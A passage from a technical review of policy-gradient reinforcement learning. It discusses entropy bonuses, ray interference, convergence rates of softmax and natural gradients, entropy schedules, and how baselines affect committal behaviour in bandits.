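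The second experiment used three MuJoCo tasks: Hopper (a robot with one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional running animal). The policies were Gaussian, with a mean that depended linearly on the state and a standard deviation σ that stayed fixed throughout each run. Ahmed and colleagues trained them with REINFORCE on 128 episodes per update, searched over learning rates, and used five random seeds per setting. They scored each policy with its noise switched off, so the added randomness of a large σ did not lower the score.

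On Hopper and Walker2d, the wider policies learned faster and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of policies with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate was 10 times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, wider policies learned somewhat faster, but every value of σ led to a similar final reward, and the random seed mattered more.

Ahmed and colleagues explain the learning rates by curvature. A constant learning rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved part of the objective that training passes through. On Hopper, the curvature varied widely during training when σ was small and much less when σ was large. On HalfCheetah, σ had little effect on this variation.

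Noise may still account for part of the gap in learning rates. REINFORCE multiplies each return by (a − μ)/σ², whose typical size is 1/σ, so if the returns vary about as much at both settings, the estimates are ten times noisier at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. The experimenters used large batches to limit this effect, but a larger batch reduces the noise at both settings by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

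They also argue that HalfCheetah counts against the exploration account, because narrow policies explore less and yet did just as well there. This argument seems weak, because HalfCheetah may need less exploration. Their broader warning is more convincing. Although the three tasks have similar mechanics, anyone who tested only Hopper and Walker2d would have drawn a different conclusion about entropy.

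Fixing the spread is an imperfect stand-in for an entropy bonus. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when a Gaussian policy has separate parameters for its mean and its spread, the direct entropy gradient changes only the spread. Setting σ by hand therefore isolates the quantity that a bonus acts on. But a bonus may be too weak to stop the reward gradient from shrinking σ. In these runs σ couldn't shrink, so the narrow policies were narrow from the first update and none became narrow too early during training. The results show that narrow policies learn badly on two of the three tasks, which is a reason to want a bonus, but they don't show that a bonus would have kept the policies wide.

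Ahmed and colleagues say that five seeds per setting give them limited statistical power for fine comparisons. A factor of 2 to 8 is large enough that the overall pattern on Hopper and Walker2d is probably real, but the ranking of particular values of σ is much less certain.

### Smoothing, and what it costs

A Gaussian policy never gets the reward of one exact action. It gets an average over nearby actions, and averaging smooths out bumps, as *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) had already pointed out. Suppose an action a earns −a² + 0.3 cos(10a), which is a broad hill covered in ripples, with its top at a = 0. A learner that always takes its mean action μ faces four false peaks besides the true one. A Gaussian policy climbs the average instead:

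−μ² − σ² + 0.3 e^(−50σ²) cos(10μ).

At σ = 0.1, the ripples shrink to 61% of their height and two false peaks remain. At σ = 0.3, they shrink to about 1% and no false peaks remain. The policy then earns only −0.09 on average at the remaining peak, against 0.30 for the best action. But its mean is at the best action, so it earns 0.30 once training ends and the noise is turned off.

This suggests starting with a wide policy and narrowing it gradually. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms Implicitly Optimize by Continuation*, Bolland, Louppe and Ernst (2023) connect this strategy to an older technique for functions with many peaks, which climbs a heavily smoothed version of the function first and then sharpens it in stages. They conclude that an algorithm should set the policy's spread to avoid local peaks, instead of letting the reward determine it. Nobody has a general rule for how fast to narrow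 the policy, and according to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024), there is no satisfying theory of how a changing spread affects the speed of learning.

More spread isn't always better. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) trained a hopper to stand still, using four fixed values of σ with five seeds each. Training went well at 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. They also started a simulated two-propeller drone at the optimal policy for hovering. Its score fell after one round of training and never recovered. The drone flips unless both propellers push equally hard, so the optimum is a narrow spike that the averaging smoothed away.

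An entropy bonus can have a similar drawback. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) mapped the whole objective for a car that starts in the shallower of two valleys and earns more reward in the deeper one. The policy has only two parameters, a steering strength and a spread. The table shows the policy's true return at each peak of the objective as the entropy coefficient grows.

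| Entropy coefficient | Return at the highest peak | Return at the false peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 64.1 | no false peak |

At a coefficient of 0.5 the trap is gone, but the best remaining policy returns 64.1, barely more than the 62.2 that the trap offered in the first place. The small coefficients cost little and leave the trap where it was. (A bonus for visiting varied positions, instead of taking varied actions, removed the false peak at a cost of only 0.1, but it is expensive to estimate.)

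### Ray interference

Also in 2019, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, described a plateau that starts in a different way. It arises in tasks with several components, such as the rooms of a video game or a series of opponents, when two conditions hold together:

- The components interfere, so that an update which improves one makes another worse. This is common when a single neural network handles all of them.
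- Performance and learning are coupled, so that the agent learns slowly about whatever it does badly. A policy-gradient agent generates its own training data, and a policy that almost never succeeds at a component produces almost no useful data about it.

The agent then learns one component at a time. While it learns the first, it gets worse at the second. By the time the first is finished, the second has so little probability of success that learning almost stops. (The name comes from a diagram of the learning paths, which looks a little like a ray fish.)

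The smallest example has two contexts and two actions. The reward is 1 for taking action 1 in context 1 or action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. Each context has its own weights, but the policy also has a bias that shifts an action's logit in both contexts. Learning to take action 2 in context 2 therefore makes action 2 more likely in context 1, where it is wrong. The cosine of the angle between the two contexts' gradients is −0.5 everywhere, so they always partly conflict.

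Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the right action in each context, and write u₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). With exact gradients and small steps, the probabilities change at the rates

J₁: 2u₁² − u₁u₂

J₂: 2u₂² − u₁u₂.

The first term in each comes from the component's own learning and the second from the interference. If u₂ is more than twice u₁, J₁ falls while J₂ rises. Schaul and colleagues call this "winner-take-all" and calculate that about 59% of starting points near zero lie in a winner-take-all region, assuming every direction from the origin in the (J₁, J₂) plane is equally likely.

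Starting from J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.15, with a step size of 0.1, the agent needs about 50 updates to bring J₂ to 0.5. Meanwhile J₁ falls, eventually to 0.007, and doesn't reach 0.5 until about update 1,800. Between about updates 200 and 1,700, the total reward stays close to 1 out of a possible 2. Without the shared bias, J₁ would have reached 0.5 after about 250 updates.

During the plateau, the agent is near a saddle point at J₁ = 0 and J₂ = 1, where the gradient is zero although the objective still rises in some directions. The closer a learning path comes to this point, the more slowly it proceeds. Where J₁ + J₂ = 1, the total reward rises at a rate of 2J₁²(1 − J₁)², which is 0.016 for J₁ = 0.1 and 0.0002 for J₁ = 0.01.

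In this example, removing either condition removes the problem. Using separate parameters ends the interference. Supervised learning, where the learner is told the right action, keeps the same interference but has no plateau, because the update no longer shrinks when the right action is rare. With eight contexts and eight actions, the agents typically learned about three components quickly and then the rest one by one, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

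Schaul and colleagues only conjecture that this happens in full-sized tasks, and they note that many complex tasks show no plateaus. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, supply some evidence. Their agent for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, stopped improving at about 6,600 points. A second agent, which began every episode where the first got stuck, reached total scores of up to 14,500. Across the Atari games, the same procedure raised a standard agent's score by a median of 25%, compared with 3.3% for doubling the training time and 7.4% for doubling the network's capacity. These results support interference as a cause of plateaus, but they don't show how common it is in policy-gradient training, because the agents learned the values of actions instead.

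### Whether entropy would help with interference

Schaul and colleagues didn't test an entropy bonus. The closest thing in their paper is an agent that takes 10% of its actions at random. With two actions, such an agent tries the right one at least 5% of the time, however bad its policy is, so learning about a neglected component never stops completely. An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee this, because its gradient fades near the corner along with the reward gradient, as in the earlier two-action example.

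It still helps in the small case. Adding a bonus to the equations above, with the same starting point and step size, gives these results for context 1:

| Policy | Lowest probability of the right action | Updates to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias, no bonus | 0.007 | about 1,800 |
| Shared bias, β = 0.1 | 0.014 | about 700 |
| No shared bias, no bonus | 0.05 (the start) | about 250 |

The entropy bonus weakens the coupling because its effect, relative to the reward's, is strongest where a policy has become lopsided. It does not remove the conflict between the gradients, so J₁ still falls at first and a shorter plateau remains.

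More entropy would probably not have helped the Montezuma's Revenge agent much. Fedus and colleagues found that its memory already contained experience from beyond the plateau, but the agent couldn't learn from that experience without forgetting how to play the earlier rooms.

Most of the remedies that Schaul and colleagues discuss target one of the two conditions, interference or coupling. Separate modules, separate output layers and methods that adjust conflicting gradients all reduce interference. Training partly on exploratory data, or on data from other agents, reduces coupling. If the components are known in advance, another option is to train a separate network for each and then train a single network to imitate them all. Schaul and colleagues suggest these remedies but test few of them.

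### Measurements that separate the causes

The easiest measurement is the policy's entropy when the reward stops rising, recorded separately for different parts of the task if possible. High entropy rules out premature determinism. Bolland and colleagues studied a corridor of 15 tiles in which the agent starts at the left end and gets a reward only at the right end. A policy that goes right with probability 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 nats, almost the maximum of 0.69, but it drifts left and hardly ever reaches the reward, so its gradient estimate is exactly zero in most batches. The plateau comes from rare rewards, and raising the entropy to its maximum would only stop the drift.

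Low entropy is harder to interpret, because interference can cause it too. In the two-context example, entropy during the plateau is only about 0.04 nats in context 1 and 0.08 in context 2, which looks exactly like premature determinism. The change in entropy before the plateau is more informative. In context 1, entropy fell from 0.20 to 0.04 as the policy settled on an action that had never earned any reward there. The rewards in context 1 can't explain that fall, so the cause must lie elsewhere. In the 5×5 grid, by contrast, the policy narrowed onto a path that had earned some reward. Averaging over the whole task would hide this difference, and averaging over several runs can hide the plateaus themselves, since they occur at different times.

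A second useful number is the probability that the policy still gives to better actions, or the product of the probabilities for a sequence of actions. Measuring it requires knowing some better actions, which can come from a stronger agent, a human demonstration or an exact solution of a small task. If the probability is one in a million, the agent will rarely see the better outcome, and the narrowness of the policy is enough to explain the plateau. If it is one in ten and the reward is still flat, the agent is getting the experience but failing to learn from it, which suggests interference or noisy gradients. A probability that falls while the agent improves at another part of the task is the typical sign of ray interference.

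The most direct test is to raise the entropy from a saved checkpoint, as *Long-MDR* does. Ahmed and colleagues did part of this with a poor Hopper policy. With the action noise switched off, about 85% of the directions they sampled curved downwards, as they would near a local maximum. When they evaluated the same parameters at σ = 1, nearly all of that curvature was indistinguishable from sampling noise. The return at σ = 1 also rose steadily along a straight line from those parameters to a good policy. The same held for some other pairs of policies but not all, and they found no such pair on HalfCheetah. They didn't resume training from the poor policy, so it remains unknown whether the learner would have reached a better one.

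A full version of the test would continue training from the checkpoint twice, once with the extra entropy and once without, keeping everything else the same, including the learning rate. Both scores should exclude the bonus and the added randomness. If only the run with more entropy improves, the policy's narrowness was at least part of the reason the agent had stopped improving. But interference could still be the original cause, because a larger bonus also shortens the plateau in the two-context example.

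One can settle that question by training the stuck component alone and comparing it with joint training from the same starting weights. In the two-context example, J₁ reaches 0.5 in about 125 updates when the agent trains on context 1 alone, against 1,800 in joint training. This is even faster than the 250 updates needed without a shared bias, because the bias now speeds up learning in context 1 and nothing opposes it. The starting weights need to come from before the plateau. A policy that has already fallen to J₁ = 0.007 needs about 760 more updates even when trained on context 1 alone, against roughly 1,250 in joint training, so a test that starts there would make interference look much less important than it was.

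## Convergence theory with exact gradients (from 2019)

A quarter of the policies in the 5×5 grid ended at the smaller reward, although the gradient was exact. In the same year, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that many policies in this position aren't trapped for good. Their theorem covers tabular softmax policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every state. If the gradient is exact, the step size is small and training episodes start in every state with some probability, the policy converges to the optimal one from any starting logits. (The grid itself falls outside the theorem, because every episode there starts in the same corner.)

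The theorem gives no bound on how fast the policy converges. A softmax policy becomes deterministic only when its logits are infinitely far apart, so it approaches the optimum but never reaches it. A run can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still show a flat reward curve for an arbitrarily long time.

### How slowly the best action can recover

The first bound on the speed came from Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). Most of their argument concerns a single state, where the exact update is

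θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a) (r(a) − r̄),

with r̄ the policy's average reward. Let a* be the best action and δ = r(a*) − r̄ the gap between the reward the policy gets and the best it could get. The gradient's component for a* is π(a*)δ, so the whole gradient is at least that long:

gradient length ≥ π(a*) · δ.

This inequality rules out false peaks, since the gradient can't vanish while δ is above zero and the best action has some probability. But the gradient can still be tiny when π(a*) is tiny, and no better inequality is possible. Suppose three actions pay 5, 4 and 4, and their probabilities are 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. When ε is small, the gap is almost 1, but the gradient's norm is less than 3ε.

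The bound on speed follows in two steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each update raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Let c be the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. Each update then reduces δ by at least c²δ²/5, and adding up these reductions gives

δ ≤ 5/(c²t)

after t updates. Agarwal's theorem guarantees that c is above zero, because the best action's probability never reaches zero and eventually approaches 1.

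If the policy starts out choosing evenly among K actions, the best action's probability only rises, so c is 1/K and the gap is at most 5K²/t. With one state and exact gradients, premature determinism therefore can't happen from an even start, and a plateau can occur only if the starting policy is uneven.

Mei and colleagues also proved that, once t is large enough, the gap is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best actions. So without entropy regularisation, the gap can't shrink at a rate faster than 1/t. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, however. For three actions and Δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 45/t and the lower bound is 0.0017/t.

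The lower bound describes slow progress at the end of training, rather than an early plateau. By then the policy is nearly right, and the gradient shrinks because little remains to be gained. In the two-action example from the first section, starting from equal probabilities, the remaining gap after 10,000 updates is 0.001, which most people would consider negligible. The effect of an early plateau is captured by the constant c.

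### The same rewards from two starting points

The paper's main illustration has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One policy starts with probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and another with (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), so they differ only in which of the two good actions is slightly more likely. The first policy is close to the optimum after 100 updates, while the second needs more than 7,000 just to stop choosing the second-best action almost every time.

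At the second starting point, the second-best action is five times as probable as the best one, so the first update raises its logit more than four times as much as the best action's. This is similar to the three-action example in the first section.

The policy then goes through three phases:

- Within 100 updates it abandons the worst action and gives the second-best a probability of about 0.96.
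- The best action's probability, which rose to 0.03 along the way, falls to 0.004 by about update 2,000.
- The best action then recovers, very slowly at first, and overtakes the second-best after about 7,600 updates.

Between updates 100 and 7,400, the average reward stays between 0.88 and 0.91. The policy is converging to the optimum throughout, but the reward curve barely shows it.

The fall in the second phase depends on the worst action. As long as the policy sometimes takes it, the average reward is below 0.9 and the second-best action is better than average, so its logit keeps rising. Mei and colleagues calculated that the best action's probability can no longer fall once it is at least (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)) times the worst action's probability. This factor is 4 here. If the second-best action's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the factor would be 44.5 and the decline would last much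 longer.

The general bound is very loose for this run. With c = 0.0038, it guarantees a gap below 0.05 only after about 7 million updates, roughly a thousand times as many as the policy needs. But much longer plateaus do occur. In the same paper, a run with only five actions spent 8 million iterations near a corner, as mentioned in the first section.

### What the entropy bonus changes

With an entropy bonus, the update uses the adjusted reward r(a) − β ln π(a). The policy settles where this is the same for every action, which is the resting point given in the first section:

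π = softmax(r/β).

For the three rewards above and β = 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001. The bonus therefore leaves the policy's average reward at 0.97, about 3% below the best action's reward.

Suppose a policy is stuck with probability 0.001 on the best action and 0.999 on the second-best. Without the entropy bonus, the best action's reward is higher by 0.1. With the bonus, the difference in adjusted reward is 0.1 + 0.1 × ln(999), or 0.79. The update still multiplies this difference by the best action's probability, so the gradient for that action's logit rises eightfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0008, but remains tiny. With a step size of 2/5, the policy needs about 1,900 updates to give the two actions equal probability, compared with 12,700 without the bonus.

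This is a better result than in the first section, where the same β shortened an escape from p = 0.001 only from 10,100 updates to 6,400. The bonus has more influence when the actions have similar rewards, and the difference is 0.1 here but was 1 there. However, when rewards are similar, the bonus also distorts the final policy most, and a plateau loses the least reward.

The bonus helps the policy that starts at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) more, because it acts before the policy reaches the corner. The best action's probability rises to 0.03, as before, but never drops below 0.02 afterwards. It overtakes the second-best action's probability after about 370 updates instead of 7,600.

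Mei and colleagues proved that with a fixed β, the gap to the best *regularised* objective shrinks exponentially, as exp(−2ηβct), where c is the lowest probability any action has during training. The proof requires c to stay above zero, which the bonus ensures. Without a bonus, the probabilities of inferior actions go to zero as the policy converges, so the proof fails.

They explain the faster rate by the shape of the objective near its peak. Adding the bonus makes the lower limit on the gradient proportional to the square root of the gap, rather than to the gap itself. If the gap is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, so the gradient can stay much larger as the policy nears the peak.

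The exponential rate doesn't rule out long plateaus, because the exponent can be tiny. In the three-action example, c can't be higher than 0.00009, the worst action's probability at the final policy. With β = 0.1 and a step size of 2/5, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the gap halves about every 96,000 updates. With β = 0.05, the guaranteed halving time is more than a billion updates. The actual run is far faster, so the theorem doesn't explain why the policy recovered within 370 updates with the bonus. The theorem supports Ahmed and colleagues' claim that entropy can help even when the gradient has no noise, but the rate it proves mostly describes the last stage of convergence.

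### Log barriers and natural gradients

Agarwal and colleagues studied a stronger penalty, called a log barrier. It adds

ω/(number of states × number of actions) × Σ ln π(a|s)

to the objective, summed over every action in every state, where ω sets the strength. Since ln π goes to minus infinity as π goes to zero, a policy pays heavily for neglecting any action.

With one state and K actions, the barrier adds ω(1/K − π(a)) to the push on each logit. For a rare action this is close to ω/K, however rare the action is. At ω = 0.1 and three actions, an action with a probability of 0.001 gets an extra push of 0.033, whereas an entropy bonus with β = 0.1 adds only 0.0007. The barrier also makes it easy to see that the policy can't get stuck far from the optimum. If every logit has stopped moving, then

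π(a) = (ω/K)/(ω + r̄ − r(a)),

and this can be positive for the best action only if r(a*) − r̄ is less than ω. Any policy at which the gradient vanishes is therefore within ω of the best reward.

However, the barrier discourages low probabilities for bad actions as much as for good ones. For the three rewards above, the final policy still takes the worst action 3.5% of the time, compared with about 0.01% under the entropy bonus. Cen and Chi (2023) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that practitioners use the barrier less than the entropy bonus.

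Natural policy gradients change the update instead of the objective. They rescale the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities, using a matrix called the Fisher information. For a tabular softmax policy, this cancels the factor π(a). Each logit then moves in proportion to its action's advantage, whether the action is common or rare. With one state the new policy is

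π(a) × exp(η r(a)), rescaled to sum to one.

The odds of the best action against the second-best grow by a factor of exp(ηΔ) at every update. Making the starting odds ten times worse therefore adds a fixed number of updates, whereas under the ordinary gradient it multiplies the total number by about ten.

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, combined natural gradients with entropy regularisation. With one state, the error in the log-probabilities is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at every update, and this rate does not depend on how rare any action is. Using the same three rewards, they found that the natural gradient with entropy took a more direct path to the final policy than the ordinary gradient with entropy.

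Both methods also converged faster at β = 1 than at β = 0.1. But at β = 1 the final policy earns only 0.80 on average, less than the 0.9 it would earn in the corner that the bonus is supposed to keep it out of.

The next table compares the methods from the bad starting point, (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), all with exact gradients and a step size of 2/5.

| Method | Updates until the best action is the most probable | Average reward in the long run |
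|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | about 7,600 | approaches 1 |
| Ordinary gradient, entropy bonus with β = 0.1 | about 370 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary gradient, log barrier with ω = 0.1 | about 180 | 0.95 |
| Natural gradient | 41 | approaches 1 |
| Natural gradient, entropy bonus with β = 0.1 | 24 | 0.97 |

The natural gradient removes the plateau without an entropy bonus and without lowering the final reward, although equal step sizes don't make the methods strictly comparable, because natural updates are larger. When the gradient is exact, the factor π(a) is the main cause of the plateau, so a bonus adds little to a method that cancels this factor.

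Mei (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, proposes a method that also works without a bonus. Mei calls the trap in the three-action example "self-trapping", in which actions with negative advantages reinforce the action the policy currently favours and can make the best action less likely. The method gates each action's contribution to the gradient by the product of its advantage and −ln π(a). This product is largest for good actions the policy rarely takes. In a limiting version of the method, the time to escape a corner grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio.

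### Exponential time when rewards are delayed

With many states, even a policy that starts out uniform can get stuck. The bound from Mei and colleagues still applies, but c becomes the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state at any time, and their proof allows c to be extremely small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a task where c is that small in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*.

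Their conditions are otherwise generous to the learner. The gradient is exact, the policy starts even, training starts in every state equally often, and no state has more than three actions. The discount factor γ is above 0.96 and the step size is below (1 − γ)²/5, a range that includes the step sizes in the earlier proofs. The number of updates needed to bring the average gap down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1, is then at least

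(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The number of states has an exponent that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.

The task is a chain of key states, each with many auxiliary states attached. The first two key states need at least |S|/η updates each. After that, the number of updates each key state needs is roughly the number needed by the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

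The times multiply in this way because the value of the right action in one state depends on what the policy does further along the chain. Until the policy has learned those later states, the right action has a lower value than its alternatives, so the update correctly makes it less likely. By the time it becomes the best action, its probability is tiny, and the longer this takes, the smaller that probability is. The two-action example in the first section worked the same way, except that it involved a faulty estimate, while here each gradient is exactly right for the current policy.

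Li and colleagues designed this example as a worst case. The theorem requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6), which is already about 240 million times that constant at γ = 0.96, and they don't give the constants. The result rules out a general guarantee of reasonable speed for the ordinary gradient, but it doesn't show that typical tasks behave like this.

Two of the alternatives have general guarantees. For natural gradients without entropy, Agarwal and colleagues proved that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates are enough to get within ε of the optimum, regardless of the number of states or actions. At γ = 0.99, where the return can be as high as 100, getting within 1 of the best return takes at most 20,000 updates. Their bound for the log barrier is polynomial, growing with the square of the number of states and of actions and with (1 − γ)^(−6). With 100 states, 4 actions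 and the same γ and ε, the bound is at least 10¹⁷ updates, which rules out exponential time but is too large to be useful.

The ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus, which is closest to what most people use, has no such guarantee. It converges exponentially, but at a rate that depends on the lowest probability of any action in any state, and Cen and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't rule out exponential dependence on the number of states or on 1/(1 − γ). The theorem from Li and colleagues doesn't resolve this either, because it covers only training without regularisation. Cen and Chi note that the bonus generally doesn't make the objective concave unless β is unreasonably large.

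### Lowering the coefficient during training

A fixed β leaves a permanent loss, which Cen and colleagues bound at

β ln(number of actions)/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, 18 actions, γ = 0.99 and the common setting β = 0.01, the loss is at most 2.9 out of a highest possible return of 100. To guarantee a policy within ε of the optimum, the analysis sets β to (1 − γ)ε/(4 ln(number of actions)). For ε = 1 that is about 0.0009, roughly a tenth of the usual value. Guaranteeing near-optimal final reward may therefore require a bonus too small to do much to prevent early plateaus.

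The obvious solution is to start with a larger β and then reduce it. Mei and colleagues analysed two ways of doing this, both for problems with a single state.

The two-stage version keeps the bonus on until the best action is the most probable one, then removes it. After that, the best action's probability is at least 1/K and can only rise, so the second stage has no plateau, whatever the starting policy was. But their bound on the length of the first stage grows with exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. The right time to switch also depends on Δ, which isn't available to the learner. They suggest switching when the policy stops changing much, which is sensible, but the policy also changes little during a plateau.

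The gradual version sets β = αΔ/ln t at update t, where α is a constant. The target policy softmax(r/β) then takes the second-best action t^(−1/α) times as often as the best. With α = 0.5, the ratio at update 1,000 is one in a million. So the target approaches the optimum quickly, even though β only falls by two thirds between updates 100 and one million.

The proof does not establish that the policy keeps up with the moving target, because the policy's guaranteed speed depends on the probability of its rarest action, which now goes to zero. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to ln t/t^(1/α) in some cases, which would be faster than 1/t for α below 1, and their simulations are consistent with this. The schedule also requires knowing Δ. If the user guesses a value ten times too large, the second-best action is still 6% as probable as the best at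 update one million, again with α = 0.5.

Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, removed the need to know Δ by training in stages and halving β at each one. To prove a rate, they assume that the constant linking the gradient to the gap shrinks only as a power of β, β^p with p at least 1. They call this assumption benign, but it stands in for the hardest part of the proof, because the proven bound on the constant shrinks exponentially. Under the assumption, the number of updates needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε^p. In the best case, p = 1, this matches the 1/ε rate of the ordinary gradient without entropy. They acknowledge that they don't prove a theoretical advantage for the bonus.

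Their experiments are more favourable, but only for bad starts. With exact gradients, they compared three methods on problems with ten actions, averaging over 50 random sets of rewards:

| Method | Even start | Start with 0.9999 on the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy | converges | stays in the flat region for a long time |
| Fixed β = 0.1 | stops short of the optimum | escapes quickly, then stops short of the optimum |
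| β halved in stages | about the same as no entropy | clearly better than no entropy |

The pattern was the same with gradients estimated from samples, in runs of a million updates. When the policy started uniform, the staged method did about as well as most of the methods without entropy regularisation. It beat all of those methods when the policy started with probability 0.999 on the worst action.

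The staged method had some advantage because Lu and colleagues chose its settings with a grid search on separate problems, whereas the ordinary gradient in the exact comparison ran at one fixed step size from the theory. But the result also follows from the three-action calculations, where the bonus mattered because the starting policy was lopsided. The practical question is then how often training produces lopsided policies by itself, which experiments that start with them can't answer.

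The same paper weakens the case for using entropy to speed up the final approach. Lu and colleagues let the step size grow as the policy neared the optimum, which made up for the shrinking gradient, and proved an exponential convergence rate without an entropy bonus. One version is impractical because it requires knowing the best achievable reward, but they also observed fast convergence with a simpler rule. The proven rate still depends on the lowest probability of the best action, however, so the proof does not rule out an early plateau.

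### Conditions that real training runs break

One small gap between these theorems and practice is the step size. For tasks with several states, the proofs for the ordinary gradient use a step size of (1 − γ)³/8, or about one eight-millionth at γ = 0.99. When Lu and colleagues used this formula on three small tasks, the policy made almost no progress. A user would choose a larger step, but the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

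Neural networks break a more basic assumption of the proofs for tabular policies, that each logit moves independently, because almost every weight in a network affects many states. The proofs therefore don't cover even the two-context example of ray interference, where a single shared bias was enough to create a long plateau. Agarwal and colleagues extended their analysis of natural gradients to restricted policies, including some neural ones, but the guarantee then contains error terms that more training doesn't remove. These terms reflect how well the policy's features can represent the values of actions and how well the training data cover the states that matter.

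Mei gives an exact counterexample in which the gated gradient's escape mechanism fails once actions share parameters. The method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient when a shared network was trained to classify handwritten digits for reward. It can therefore work even when the theorem's conditions aren't met and its guarantee no longer applies.

The agent also usually has to estimate the gradient from samples. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) gave the first proof that the ordinary gradient with an entropy bonus still converges globally in this case. Cen and colleagues showed that when the estimated action values contain errors, their natural gradient method converges at the same rate until it reaches a floor proportional to the largest error. This result requires a decent estimate for every action, including those the policy almost never takes. When the estimates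 come from the policy's own samples, natural gradients can make the policy settle permanently on a bad action, which reverses their advantage in the table above.

The assumption that training episodes can start in any state may be the least realistic. In Mei and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads back to the same state, so each state is a separate problem. If no episode starts in a given state, the gradient for its logits is zero and they never change, so the policy there can stay arbitrarily bad forever. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, even with exact gradients, the speed of ordinary gradient methods must depend on how well the starting states cover the states an optimal policy would visit.

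The entropy bonus doesn't help with this, because its gradient with respect to a logit contains the same factor d(s), the frequency with which the policy visits the state, as the reward's gradient. A log barrier does act in unvisited states, since it sums over all states, but it only keeps the policy random there and supplies no information about which action is best. Mei and colleagues make the related point that the randomness an entropy bonus encourages takes no account of what the agent is uncertain about. The bonus gives equal weight to an action whose result the agent has seen a thousand times and one it has never taken.

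## Sampling noise, baselines and step size (from 2020)

The natural gradient escaped a bad start fastest when the gradient was exact. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that the same method can trap the agent permanently when it has to estimate the gradient from its own actions. They worked mostly with bandits, which are tasks with a single state whose actions are called arms.

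### How a low baseline locks in a choice

The agent pulls one arm a, receives reward r and, under the sampled natural gradient, changes that arm's logit:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + α(r − b)/π(a),

where b is the baseline and α the step size. If b is lower than every reward, r − b is always positive, so the arm just pulled becomes more probable however bad it is. The agent is then more likely to pull it again, which reinforces it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline does the opposite, because the agent backs away from most of what it has just tried.

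Their smallest example has two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so each pull of the worse arm counts as a gain of 1. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds and a step size of 0.5. If it keeps pulling the worse arm, the better arm's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27, then 0.16, then 0.09. The chance that it never tries the better arm is about 24%, compared with about 1 in 400 for a step size of 0.1. This is the absorbing barrier that Williams described, but the agent reaches it much faster.

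Dividing by π(a) can also cause failure in a second way. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the policy gives the better arm a probability of 0.99. One time in a hundred the agent pulls the worse arm, and that pull shifts the difference between the logits by 0.1/0.01 = 10. The better arm's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.004, and the chance that the agent ever tries it again is about 5%. The plain gradient would have shifted the difference by 0.1 and left the probability at 0.989.

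### Equal variance, opposite behaviour

Chung and colleagues tested whether noise explains these failures by comparing baselines that give gradient estimates with equal variance. This variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so b* − ½ and b* + ½ give the same variance.

The experiment had three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy gave them probabilities of about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became deterministic, and some of the 15 runs settled on the arm with reward 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm. Some runs also failed to reach it with b*, although b* minimises the noise. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, which is the usual choice in practice, every run reached the best arm, but slowly.

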